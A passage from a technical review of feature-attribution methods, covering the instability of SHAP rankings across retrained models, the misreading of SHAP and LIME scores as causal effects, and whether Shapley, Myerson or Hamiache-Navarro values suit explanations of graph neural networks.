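Under these definitions, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. To be faithful to both models, a stable ranking would have to place each of the two features above the other, which is impossible. The three-way conflict appears only if "faithful" means that the ranking never contradicts a model, which would allow ties. Caraker and colleagues rely on this weaker meaning when they recommend ties as a solution. They also acknowledge, in a comparison with Arrow's theorem about voting, that almost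 by definition a fixed ranking cannot agree with conflicting models.

Equally good models can conflict when swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If a model scores the two features differently, swapping those inputs gives a new model that is just as accurate but has the two scores reversed. If the training procedure has no built-in preference for either feature, each order comes up half the time.

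This argument holds only if the features are interchangeable, which is a much stronger condition than correlation. In the paper's own results on Lending Club loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet age contributed about three times as much, and the researchers found no unstable pairs in the data. These results contradict the abstract's claim that for collinear pairs "ranking reduces to a coin flip".

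The theorem also covers conditional SHAP values if the features have equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph, but it concerns only the order of the scores. In the example with coefficients 1.5 and 0.5, someone with a value of 1 for both features gets interventional scores of 1.5 and 0.5, but conditional scores of 1.01 and 0.99. Retraining could still reverse the conditional order, but a reader who saw the scores would treat the two features as equal.

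### How lopsided the scores become

The core theorem assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist. Caraker and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify the theorem, along with bounds that need further axioms. Writing the proofs in Lean also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of those axioms. The bounds follow from the axioms, but they describe real models only as well as the axioms do.

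The best-known bound concerns boosted trees. Once the first feature has supplied the first split, the part of the second feature that the first can't predict has variance $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. One axiom says that later splits divide between the two features in the ratio 1 to $1-\rho^2$. Another says that a feature's score is proportional to its number of splits. Together they imply that the first feature's score exceeds the second's by a factor of

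$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

which is about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

Caraker and colleagues checked the first axiom by counting splits in 100-tree boosted models trained on simulated data with two groups of five correlated features.

| Tree depth | Ratio of splits, correlation 0.3 | Ratio of splits, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
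| 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |
| Predicted by the axioms | 1.10 | 5.26 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the observed imbalance is far smaller than predicted, and for deeper trees it depends little on the correlation. A corrected formula, $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, does not fit trees of depth 10, but it fits trees of depth 1 fairly well with $\alpha$ around 0.6, because a single split captures only part of a feature's signal.

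The proportionality axiom is no more accurate. In 50 boosted models trained on breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues divided each feature's SHAP score by its number of splits. If the axiom held exactly, this quotient would be the same for every feature in a model. Its standard deviation was 35% of its mean for trees of depth 1, and about 66% for depths 6 and 10. They accept that their formulas give only orders of magnitude. The factor of 5.3 is therefore a poor estimate for real boosted models, although the core theorem doesn't depend on it.

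### How often retraining changes a ranking

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public data sets. On each one they trained 20 boosted models that differed only in their random seed, which determined the rows and columns each tree could use. They ranked each model's features by mean absolute SHAP value on a fixed set of records. They counted a data set as unstable if at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about the order of any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. By this standard, 52 of the data sets (68%) were unstable.

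The survey counted a data set towards its 68% if even one pair of features was unstable, including pairs in which both features hardly mattered. It did not measure how often the most important feature changes, although the paper's introduction describes the 68% that way. Data sets with more features have more pairs that can fail the test, which helps to explain why the rate was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with more.

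The researchers call 68% a conservative figure, because a pair whose order reverses in 10% of models has only a 32% chance of failing the test. But a pair that reverses in just 5% of models still has a 7.5% chance of failing. With 20 such pairs, the chance that at least one would fail is about 79% if the pairs were independent. So the survey may overcount unstable data sets as well as undercount them.

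A more convincing individual case comes from the breast cancer data, where two measures of cell nucleus size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped order in 48% of comparisons between models. Some of the instability came from using different test records for each model. With the data fixed and only the seed varied, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

Estimation error explains little of this instability. Across 20 neural networks trained on the same data, 87% of pairs were unstable. When the researchers explained a single network 20 times with different background samples, only 11% were unstable.

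Borrowers could be affected too. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, the researchers trained 25 models. For 43% of the rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model was used.

A lender normally uses only one of those models, however, and SHAP can describe that model correctly. Caraker and colleagues call SHAP audits for proxy discrimination "provably unreliable" when features are collinear. This is fair if the auditor draws conclusions about the lender's methods in general or examines a retrained copy, but it doesn't follow for an audit of the model in use, because how much that model relies on postcode doesn't depend on what another seed would have produced.

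### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend a method they call DASH, which trains at least 25 models with different seeds and averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over them. The lender can keep using the original model, since only the explanation changes. The averaged models have to be trained separately. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that a single very large boosted model makes the instability worse.

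In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the order of two features changed in 18.7% of comparisons between single models and in 3.7% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. Resampling the records used to explain one model made no difference.

How many models are enough depends on the pair. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two features' expected scores, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference across models. To keep the chance of the wrong order below 5%, the number of models must be at least about

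$$2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Averaging 25 models is enough if $\Delta$ is at least a third of $\sigma$. For the two measures of nuclear size, $\Delta$ was about 0.15 of $\sigma$, so the formula requires 120 models. With averages of 25, the order of the two measures still changed 30% of the time. The paper reports no changes with averages of 50, but only 50 models had been trained, so if the samples contained no repeats, every average used the same 50 models and the order could not have changed.

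For perfectly interchangeable features, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them reliably. As models are added, the two averages get closer together, but chance still decides which is larger, so identifying a tie requires an explicit rule. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error and treat the order as unreliable if the result is below 1.96. A low value may also mean that there were too few models to detect a real difference, so "unresolved" would often be more accurate than "tied".

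Averaging over seeds also doesn't account for chance variation in the training data. If all 25 models learn from the same records, a chance pattern in those records can make one feature seem more important in every model. The average ranking then looks stable, even though a new sample might reverse it. Training on new samples as well as with new seeds would help to reveal this.

Whether a tie loses information depends on the question. A researcher who asks which of two interchangeable measurements better predicts a disease should get a tie, because both predict it equally well. But a rejected borrower was scored by one particular model. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling such a borrower that income and the debt ratio are jointly the main risk factors. If the lender's model relies almost entirely on income, that answer is wrong, and paying off debt may not help. The borrower needs the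 importance scores from the model used for the decision, with a warning not to treat them as facts about credit risk in general.

### Reading effects in the data from SHAP and LIME

Researchers often treat the scores as facts about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 business papers that explained a model with SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42% clearly used the scores to draw conclusions about the data, and another 15% used ambiguous wording. Some researchers interpreted a positive score as a positive effect on the real-world outcome, and others took the top-ranked features to be the factors that most influence it.

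Ragodos and colleagues tested these readings on simulated data with known *marginal effects*, the change in the outcome when a feature rises by one unit. They generated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features, approved or rejected them by a linear rule, and trained a neural network that predicted 86% of the decisions correctly. For 100 applicants, they checked whether the scores had the same signs as the true effects, ranked the features in the same order and identified the largest effects.

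SHAP matched the signs and the order no better than random numbers. LIME, run without binning the features, did better. In one case, SHAP gave its largest positive score to an applicant's number of late payments. The applicant had none, while the average was 12, so the score correctly showed that having none had helped. Someone who read it as a marginal effect would conclude that late payments improve the chance of a loan.

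The researchers repeated the test on 100 data sets with 3 to 100 independent features, linear rules and no noise. With more than 20 features, SHAP's signs were right less than half the time, and LIME's only about half the time. SHAP's result is weak evidence about the quality of its approximation, because a feature's score in a linear model changes sign at the feature's average. Even exact scores for the true rule would have the "right" sign only half the time if values fell equally often on either side. LIME's result is more worrying because, without binning, its coefficients are supposed to approximate slopes.

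The Bank of England staff post found nearly perfect rankings for independent features, probably because it ranked features over a whole data set, whereas Ragodos and colleagues compared rankings one applicant at a time. But a ranking over a whole data set doesn't measure marginal effects either, because a feature's mean absolute SHAP value also depends on how widely the feature varies.

Several changes brought the scores closer to the true effects:

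- **Rescaling SHAP.** Dividing each score by the feature's distance from its average raised the mean rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6. This makes sense for a linear model, but the result becomes unstable when a value is close to the average.
- **Independent features.** LIME rarely or never found the largest effects when credit score depended on other features, but it found the top three reliably when all ten were independent. Part of this gain comes from the definition of a marginal effect, which included effects through other features. When credit score depends on late payments, a late payment has an indirect effect that a score for the model's direct use of late payments would miss.
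- **A more accurate or simpler model.** Scores improved with the network's accuracy. They also improved when a network with two hidden units replaced one with 100, with almost no loss of accuracy. Even an almost perfect classifier did not produce perfect signs.
- **A wider LIME.** Increasing both the bandwidth and the number of samples to 10,000 helped. The true rule was linear, however, so there was no local curvature to lose. On the earlier function $x-x^3$, a wide bandwidth gives a slope with the wrong sign at zero.
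- **Averaging.** Averaging 100 LIME runs on one network helped, as did averaging LIME's scores over ten networks. Averaging over networks brought no significant improvement for SHAP, even after rescaling.

The researchers also applied a combination of these changes to real home-loan data. They treated the coefficients of a published logistic regression as the true effects, and the results of both methods moved closer to them. This shows better agreement with the regression, which may omit factors that affected the lenders' decisions.

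Ragodos and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME can suggest hypotheses about data but can't confirm them. Their experiments support this for marginal effects.

### From an accurate model to a claim about the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a better model and a better explanation would not together show scientists whether the model reaches its predictions in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Reliability tests only compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness tests only compare the explanation with the model.

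DeGrave and others trained neural networks to detect a viral respiratory infection in chest X-rays. The explanations highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, and the networks did rely on them. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

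In the second case, the misleading feature predicts correctly on all the data anyone can test. Suppose sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones. A model that uses the position and a model that uses signs of the disease then make the same predictions on every available image, and collecting more images of the same kind won't distinguish the two models. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them. Researchers could create such an image by editing an existing one, or find a ward that positions everyone alike, but both options require knowledge from outside the model.

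In the third case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. Oh and Jin point out that another model could produce the same outputs by a different internal mechanism, and that even perfect reliability and faithfulness cannot show which mechanism matches the real one.

This case matters less for SHAP and LIME, which use only a model's outputs. Two models that agree on every input have the same exact SHAP values for the same background data, even if they work differently inside. If the phenomenon is also a function of those inputs, its SHAP values are the same too. The scores would correctly describe how the outcome depends on the inputs, but not the mechanism in between. However, the agreement has to cover combinations of inputs that never occur naturally and values that someone sets deliberately. Tests on ordinary data can't establish such broad agreement, so the second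 case is the more serious problem for feature attributions.

Oh and Jin also argue that reliability and faithfulness can't justify a claim about structure, even a true one, if both can hold when the claim is false. This standard is too strict. A healthy person can test positive for a disease, but a positive test is still evidence of the disease if sick people test positive more often. Similarly, a reliable model's explanation could be evidence about the world if accurate models tend to use the features that really matter. The strength of this tendency varies by field, and estimating it takes outside knowledge, as Oh and Jin would insist.

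If two features are interchangeable, then by symmetry half of the equally accurate models rank one first and half rank the other first, so one model's ranking is no evidence about which matters more in the world. The evidence is stronger when one feature stays ahead across retrained models and new populations, though a confounder such as patient position could also produce that pattern.

Oh and Jin accept a more modest use of explanations, which is to suggest hypotheses that researchers then compare with theory or test independently. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more optimistic. It argues that scientists routinely learn from simplified models and can learn from simplified explanations too, provided they know where the simplification fails and validate the result. In practice the two positions are close, since both require a check beyond the explanation. Ragodos and colleagues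 cite a study of restaurant survival that included such a check. In that study, Zhang and Luo used SHAP to find promising predictors, then estimated their effects separately with causal forests, a method designed to estimate treatment effects.

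## Whether the Shapley value suits graph-structured data

The Shapley formula has no term for links between parts of the input, and some researchers conclude that it is the wrong rule for explaining models that take graphs as input. In a molecule, for example, chemical bonds link the atoms, and a model that predicts toxicity may depend on which atoms are neighbours. Income and credit limit in a loan application, by contrast, are linked only through correlations in the data.

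### Graphs and message passing

A *graph* consists of nodes and the edges that connect some of them. In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Such a graph may contain a nitro group, which is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms and to the rest of the molecule. Chemists associate this group with mutagenicity, the tendency to cause genetic mutations.

A *graph neural network* (GNN) gives each node a state, a list of numbers that at first describes only that node, such as which element an atom is. In every layer, each node combines its state with those of its neighbours, a step called *message passing*. After one layer, the nitrogen's state reflects both oxygens. After two layers, so does the state of the carbon atom next to the nitrogen. In general, after $L$ layers a node's state depends only on nodes at most $L$ edges away. To make a prediction about the whole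 molecule, a final step called the *readout* combines all the node states, for example by adding them up, and computes the output.

Anyone applying LIME or SHAP has to decide what counts as a feature. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) describes several choices. GraphLIME, an adaptation of LIME, scores one node's features by fitting a surrogate to the features and predictions of nearby nodes, leaving the graph unchanged. PGM-Explainer masks whole nodes by setting their features to average values, and GNNExplainer masks edges and features. GraphSVX itself extends SHAP. To explain a prediction about one node, such as the topic of a paper in a citation network, it treats that node's features and all the other nodes as players, then fits a regression like KernelSHAP's.

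### The argument that Shapley values ignore structure

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, call the Shapley value "non-ideal" for graphs. Their argument has four premises:

1. A GNN's output depends on how the nodes are connected as well as on their features.
2. The weight of a coalition in the Shapley formula depends only on its size.
3. A disconnected coalition therefore counts as much as a connected one of the same size.
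4. Nodes with no connection between them cannot interact, so the scores should not depend on what they achieve together.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. A grammar parser turns each sentence into a graph whose nodes are words. In the graph of the positive sentence "is still quite good-natured and not a bad way to spend an ...", "not" has an edge to "bad" but none to "good". The Shapley value of "good" nevertheless includes its contribution to a coalition that contains "not" and lacks "bad". They argue that the resulting pair, "not good", lowers the score of "good", which is important to the positive prediction. They propose leaving out this coalition and letting "not" and "good" interact only when "bad" is there to connect them.

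The first three premises are correct. The fourth is doubtful because the Shapley formula multiplies each weight by a change in the model's output, and that output may already reflect the missing connections, depending on the value function.

### Two values that use the graph

The *Myerson value*, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1977, is the Shapley value of a modified game. If $S/G$ denotes the connected pieces into which a coalition $S$ falls in the graph $G$, the modified payoff is

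$$v_G(S)=\sum_{T\in S/G}v(T).$$

Under the Myerson value, a connected coalition keeps its payoff, while a disconnected one gets the sum of what its pieces earn separately. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) justifies this on the grounds that players who cannot communicate cannot achieve the payoff of working together. The Myerson value is also the only rule that satisfies both component efficiency and fairness, as stated by Yamada, Matsubae and Akamatsu (2025) in *An Edge-Based Shapley Value for Supply Chain Network Analysis*. *Component efficiency* requires the scores in each separate part of the graph to add up to that part's payoff. *Fairness* requires that removing an edge change the scores of the two nodes at its ends by the same amount.

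Zhang and colleagues object to fairness. If someone removes the edge between "good" and "quite", they expect "quite" to lose more, because it means little alone while "good" remains positive. They therefore use the *Hamiache-Navarro (HN) value*, a rule from the game theorists Gérard Hamiache and Florian Navarro that repeatedly passes the gains from cooperation between neighbours:

1. For each connected coalition $S$ and each neighbouring node $j$, calculate the surplus from joining them, $v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)-v(\{j\})$.
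2. Add a fixed fraction $\tau$ of every such surplus to the payoff of $S$.
3. Give each disconnected coalition the sum of its pieces' new payoffs.
4. Repeat with the new payoffs until they stop changing. The final payoff of each single node is its HN value.

The result does not depend on $\tau$ if $\tau$ is small enough. When every pair of nodes shares an edge, the Myerson and HN values both equal the Shapley value.

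The difference is easiest to see on a path of three nodes, 1–2–3, where node 2 connects the other two. Each rule computes node 1's score as a weighted average of its marginal contributions:

| Coalition that node 1 joins | Shapley weight | Myerson weight | HN weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| node 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| node 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| nodes 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

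The Shapley value weights nodes 2 and 3 equally as partners for node 1, although only node 2 is its neighbour. Myerson's rule and the HN value give no weight to node 1 joining node 3 alone. Myerson's rule moves this weight to the first row, because node 1 adds as much to an unconnected node as it contributes alone. The HN value also shifts weight from the full path to the direct neighbour.

### Testing the argument on the path

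Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a path, and the payoff is 1 when nodes 1 and 3 are both present and 0 otherwise. Node 2 never changes the payoff, and whichever of nodes 1 and 3 joins second adds 1, so the Shapley values are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Myerson's rule sums the payoffs of the connected parts, so nodes 1 and 3 without node 2 are worth 0 + 0 = 0, and only the full path is worth 1. Each node joins last in a third of the orders, so each has a value of 1/3.

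The HN calculation takes only two rounds with $\tau=1/2$:

| Coalition | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| node 1, or node 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| node 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| nodes 1 and 2, or 2 and 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first round, the pair 1–2 receives half of the surplus of 1 that it would gain by adding node 3, and the pair 2–3 likewise receives half of the surplus from adding node 1. In the second round, each node receives, for each of its neighbours, half of the surplus of 1/2 that it would gain by pairing with that neighbour. Nodes 1 and 3 have one neighbour each and receive 1/4, while node 2 has two and receives 1/2. A third round changes nothing, so these are the HN values.

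Whether these scores improve on Shapley's depends on what the model does. Let nodes 1 and 3 be the oxygens of a nitro group and node 2 the nitrogen. A model that ignores the bonds and outputs 1 whenever it finds two oxygens has this payoff. The nitrogen has no effect on the output, so its Shapley value is correctly zero, but the Myerson value gives it a third of the credit and the HN value gives it half.

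Defenders of the Myerson value accept that this breaks the dummy axiom. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the axiom with a weaker one that considers only connected coalitions. Under the weaker axiom, a node gets no joint credit if connecting other nodes through it never adds anything to the total value of the separate pieces. This doesn't rule out credit for the nitrogen, because the two oxygens have a total value of 0 when separate and 1 when the nitrogen connects them. But that gain exists only because Myerson's rule replaces the model's actual output for the two oxygens, which is 1, with 0.

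The critics have a stronger case with a model that uses the bonds. One example is a one-layer GNN in which each atom starts with the number 1 if it is oxygen and 0 otherwise. An atom's new state is 1 if its neighbours' numbers add up to at least 2, and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of the new states. In the nitro group, the nitrogen receives a 1 from each of the two oxygens, so its new state is 1 and the output is 1.

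If an explainer removes the nitrogen from this graph, messages from the two oxygens can no longer combine, so the output for the oxygens alone is 0. Only the full path has a payoff of 1, so the ordinary Shapley values are 1/3 each, the same as Myerson's. The formula still weights coalitions by size alone, but the value function already reflects the missing connections.

### Masking a node or deleting it

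An explainer can instead keep the nitrogen and its bonds but replace its starting number with a baseline of 0. That number is already 0, so the replacement changes nothing. The nitrogen still receives both oxygens' messages, and the output for the two oxygens is 1. For the same network and molecule, the Shapley values are then 1/2 for each oxygen and 0 for the nitrogen.

| Rule | Absent nodes masked | Absent nodes deleted |
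|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Myerson | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| HN | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |

The Shapley values in the table's two columns are all correct, but they measure different things. Masking tests whether the network uses the middle atom's own features, and deletion tests whether its output depends on an atom being there at all. The Myerson and HN values cannot show this difference because they never use the model's output for a disconnected coalition, which is the only output that differs here.

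In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) prove that, when nodes are masked and the readout is linear (for example, a sum of the node states followed by a linear layer), a group of nodes has no joint effect unless some node's state can depend on all of them. With two layers, the group must fit within two edges of some node, so the first and last atoms in a chain of ten cannot interact, even though the chain connects them. The ordinary value function reflects this limit exactly, and an exact algorithm can use the limit to skip most coalitions. Myerson's rule, by contrast, only distinguishes connected coalitions from disconnected ones. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which extends Myerson's rule, allows unrestricted sharing of information within a connected piece, unlike a real GNN.

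Zhang and colleagues delete absent nodes and run the model on the rest. With deletion, the case against the Shapley value is weakest for networks that sum their node states and apply a linear output layer. Messages do not pass between disconnected pieces, so the output for a disconnected coalition is already the sum of the outputs for its pieces, apart from a constant that can be subtracted beforehand. The Myerson and Shapley values are therefore identical for every graph. In such a network, the word "not" would be unable to lower the contribution of an unconnected "good", because "good" would add the same amount with or without it.

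The HN value would still differ, as the nitro group shows. Deleting any one of the group's three atoms reduces the output to 0, so the atoms are interchangeable in their effect on the payoff. The HN value gives the nitrogen twice as much credit as an oxygen only because of its position. Zhang and colleagues want scores to reflect such structural roles, and they point out that the HN update for a single node has the same form as message passing. However, the update uses none of the network's trained weights and continues until the payoffs settle, regardless of how many layers the network has. The resemblance is therefore no evidence that the HN value describes the network better.

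The HN value does not always fit their objection to fairness either. Removing the edge between nodes 1 and 2 in the path example reduces all three HN values to zero. Node 2 loses 1/2 and node 1 loses 1/4, so the better-connected node loses more, whereas they expected it to lose less in the case of "good" and "quite".

Deletion can also hide effects that an explainer should report. Duval and Malliaros cut an absent node's edges, which has the same effect as deleting the node. A node three edges from the one being explained then cannot influence it when the nodes between them are absent, so Duval and Malliaros restore a shortest path between the two and give the nodes along it average features. They treat the broken connection as an error that their own procedure introduced, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat it as a reason to ignore a coalition.

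GraphSVX also uses the graph to select nodes, considering only those close enough to send messages to the explained node. Zhang and colleagues reply that in a deep network that neighbourhood can include the whole graph, and that the usual Shapley weights still apply within it. Both points are true, but the second matters only if the weights, rather than the payoffs, need to reflect the graph's structure.

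### When the readout mixes distant nodes

Many networks do not have a linear readout. The text model of Zhang and colleagues takes the maximum over the node states and outputs a probability, so "not" and "good" can affect each other's contributions without an edge between them. Muschalik and colleagues trained two networks, each with two layers, to predict mutagenicity. The first had a linear readout, and the second used a small neural network as its readout. The two were about equally accurate, but the second had joint effects among atoms too far apart for message passing to combine.

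Myerson's rule values a disconnected set of features as the sum of the values of its connected pieces. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018), which related the Myerson value to explanations, states that this rule assumes disconnected sets of features influence the prediction additively. If the model's readout violates this assumption, the Shapley value includes the interactions between the pieces, which the Myerson value omits.

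The error can be large for probabilities. Suppose either end of the path is enough for an output of 1, as when a molecule has two toxic groups, either of which would make it mutagenic. The Shapley values are again 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Under Myerson's rule, the two ends without the middle are worth 1 + 1 = 2, an impossible probability. Adding node 2 then appears to reduce the payoff from 2 to 1, so node 2 scores −1/3 and each end scores 2/3. The HN value is further off, with −1/2 for node 2 and 3/4 for each end. A reader would think from these scores that the middle atom made the molecule safer. For classifiers, Muschalik and colleagues explain the network's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, and adding up separate contributions is more reasonable on that scale.

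An allocation rule can use a graph's edges without assuming that the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs of its disconnected parts. Yamada and colleagues, who study supply chains, define the payoff on sets of edges and then divide it among the nodes with the Shapley formula. In one example, the payoff is the square of the number of edges present, and the graph has one part with two edges and another with one. The smaller part has a payoff of 1 on its own, but its two nodes receive 3 in total because the rule also shares out the gain from combining the parts. Such a rule could represent a GNN readout that mixes distant nodes, although Yamada and colleagues did not test it on GNNs.

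### The problem of unrealistic graphs

Bui and colleagues give a stronger reason to avoid disconnected coalitions. For a GNN trained on whole molecules, scattered fragments are unlike the training data, so its outputs for them may be unreliable. Myerson's rule runs the model only on connected subgraphs, which also reduces the number of inputs to evaluate. A chain of 20 nodes has 210 connected coalitions out of about a million, though the reduction shrinks as edges are added.

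This helps only in part, because connected fragments can be unrealistic too. A single nitrogen atom and half a benzene ring are both connected, but neither resembles the training data. Muschalik and colleagues mask features and keep every bond, partly because they cite evidence that GNNs generally perform poorly on isolated subgraphs. With masking, the graph stays connected even when the coalition is not, so the objection from Bui and colleagues does not apply in its original form. But masking also creates strange inputs. Muschalik and colleagues replace an absent atom's features with the average over the molecule, so if 60% of the atoms are carbon, the masked atom becomes 60% carbon.

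Myerson's rule also assumes that the output for a disconnected graph is the sum of the outputs for its connected pieces. This sum replaces an unreliable output, but it may be no closer to what the model does with real molecules.

### Suboptimal for which goal

In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) describe the choice of baseline, of masking or removal, and of Shapley or Myerson values as modelling decisions that together define the game. Calling the Shapley value suboptimal for graphs therefore makes sense only relative to a goal.

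If a chemist wants to know whether the one-layer network uses the fact that the middle atom is nitrogen, masking with ordinary Shapley values correctly shows that it does not. If the chemist wants to know which atoms have to be present, deletion with ordinary Shapley values gives all three equal credit. For either goal, changing the weights to favour connected coalitions can make the explanation less faithful, and does so whenever the new weights give credit to a node that has no effect.

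The Myerson and HN values are easier to justify when the goal is to find a connected fragment that a chemist would recognise, or to avoid relying on outputs for scattered graphs. Crediting the atoms that hold a fragment together is then useful, even if the network makes little use of those atoms' own features. But an explanation that matches a chemist's idea of the important fragment may not be faithful to the network, which can classify molecules correctly for reasons that no chemist would give. The same applies to the "not a bad way" example, where Zhang and colleagues report that their method gives "good" a larger share of the credit than GraphSVX does, 0.12 against 0.04. This matches how a person would explain the sentence, but it does not establish how much the model relied on the word.

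An example in the documentation of Chemprop, a program that predicts the properties of molecules, shows how the two goals can be confused. A network trained on ten small molecules to detect a hydroxy group (an oxygen bonded to a hydrogen) outputs 1.05 for phenol, a ring of six carbons with one hydroxy group attached. The Myerson values are 0.81 for the oxygen, 0.61 for the carbon next to it and −0.38 in total for the other five carbons. The documentation concludes that the model learned that the neighbouring carbon contributes as well as the oxygen. That may be true, but the Myerson value can credit a node merely for connecting others, and this carbon is the oxygen's only link to the rest of the ring. Computing ordinary Shapley values for the same network, once with masking and once with deletion, would help show whether the carbon's own features matter or only its position.

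## Tests on graph neural networks

If structure-aware values suit graphs better than Shapley values, they should also explain trained networks better. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by comparing GStarX, their program for scoring nodes by the HN value, with two methods based on Shapley values.

### The GStarX experiments

The researchers used six data sets. MUTAG, BACE and BBBP contain molecules labelled with a chemical property, such as mutagenicity. GraphSST2 and Twitter contain sentences labelled by sentiment. BA2Motifs contains artificial graphs of 25 nodes, five of which form either a house shape or a ring, and the model has to identify the shape. The researchers trained a three-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard kind of GNN, on each data set. Accuracy ranged from 69% on Twitter to 98% on BA2Motifs.

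They compared GStarX with five other methods. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer learn which edges to mask, and OrphicX uses a generative model to look for causal factors. GraphSVX estimates Shapley values by regression. SubgraphX searches for a single connected subgraph and scores each candidate by its Shapley value, treating the whole subgraph as one player.

GStarX computes exact HN values only for graphs of up to ten nodes. For a larger graph, it draws as many samples as the graph has nodes, each containing fewer than ten nodes. It then computes HN values within each sample and averages them. The average MUTAG molecule has 18 atoms, so most MUTAG scores come from fragments of at most nine atoms.

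Each method selects a subgraph $g$ of the graph $G$. If $f$ is the probability of the class that the network predicts for the full graph, the two basic measures are

$$\text{fidelity}=f(G)-f(G\setminus g),\qquad \text{inverse fidelity}=f(G)-f(g).$$

A good explanation has high fidelity, because deleting the important nodes should lower the probability, and low inverse fidelity, because those nodes alone should be enough to maintain it. Zhang and colleagues weighted fidelity by the share of nodes left out of $g$ and inverse fidelity by the share included, rescaled both to a 0–1 range where higher is better, and took their harmonic mean. They ran every method at eight subgraph sizes, leaving out between 50% and 85% of the nodes, and reported each method's best score.

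| Data set | Test graphs | GraphSVX | SubgraphX | GStarX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motifs | 100 | 0.502 | 0.605 | 0.582 |
| BACE | 152 | 0.507 | 0.552 | 0.593 |
| BBBP | 200 | 0.535 | 0.561 | 0.523 |
| GraphSST2 | 1,821 | 0.505 | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.521 | 0.525 | 0.617 |
| Twitter | 692 | 0.499 | 0.549 | 0.572 |
| Average | | 0.511 | 0.557 | 0.573 |

The other three methods averaged between 0.48 and 0.50. A subgraph scores 0.5 if the prediction stays the same both after deleting the subgraph and after keeping only the subgraph, and at these sizes no subgraph can score much above 0.65.

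GStarX beat GraphSVX on five of the six data sets, by 0.06 on average. It beat SubgraphX on four and lost on two, with an average lead of 0.016. Nearly all of that lead comes from the 20 test molecules in MUTAG. On the other five data sets, GStarX averaged 0.564 and SubgraphX 0.563. GStarX also led in tests on two other kinds of GNN, by 0.047 over GraphSVX on MUTAG and by 0.006 over SubgraphX on 30 sentences from GraphSST2.

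These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the weights, because both Shapley-based methods differ from GStarX in more than their weights. SubgraphX must return a connected subgraph, so on one MUTAG molecule it could include only one of the nitro groups. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lower score to that restriction.

GraphSVX may have estimated the Shapley values badly. Heidari and Rabusseau compared its scores with exact Shapley values on two sets of small molecules. The average cosine similarity was 0.30 on one and 0.45 on the other, where 1 means the scores are proportional. They attribute the mismatch to poor convergence. A fairer test would compute exact Shapley and HN values from the same payoffs and use each to select the same number of nodes.

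On 50 molecules from BBBP, GStarX took 31 seconds per molecule, compared with 3 seconds for GraphSVX, 12 for GNNExplainer and 76 for SubgraphX. PGExplainer and OrphicX took less than 0.2 seconds per molecule, after 12 to 15 minutes of training.

### Scoring an explanation with broken graphs

For one mutagenic molecule, GStarX selected only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups. When Zhang and colleagues deleted everything else, the predicted probability of mutagenicity rose by 0.234. It rose by only 0.143 when they kept the complete nitro groups, which chemists regard as the correct explanation. The researchers conclude that the network needs only the oxygens.

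They may be right, but removing the nitrogens leaves the oxygens with no bonds, so they exchange no messages. No molecule in the training data consists only of unbonded oxygen atoms, so the network's output for such an input may have little to do with how it treats oxygen in a real molecule. The result also fits poorly with the original argument for the HN value, which was that it would make the nitrogen's importance easier to recognise.

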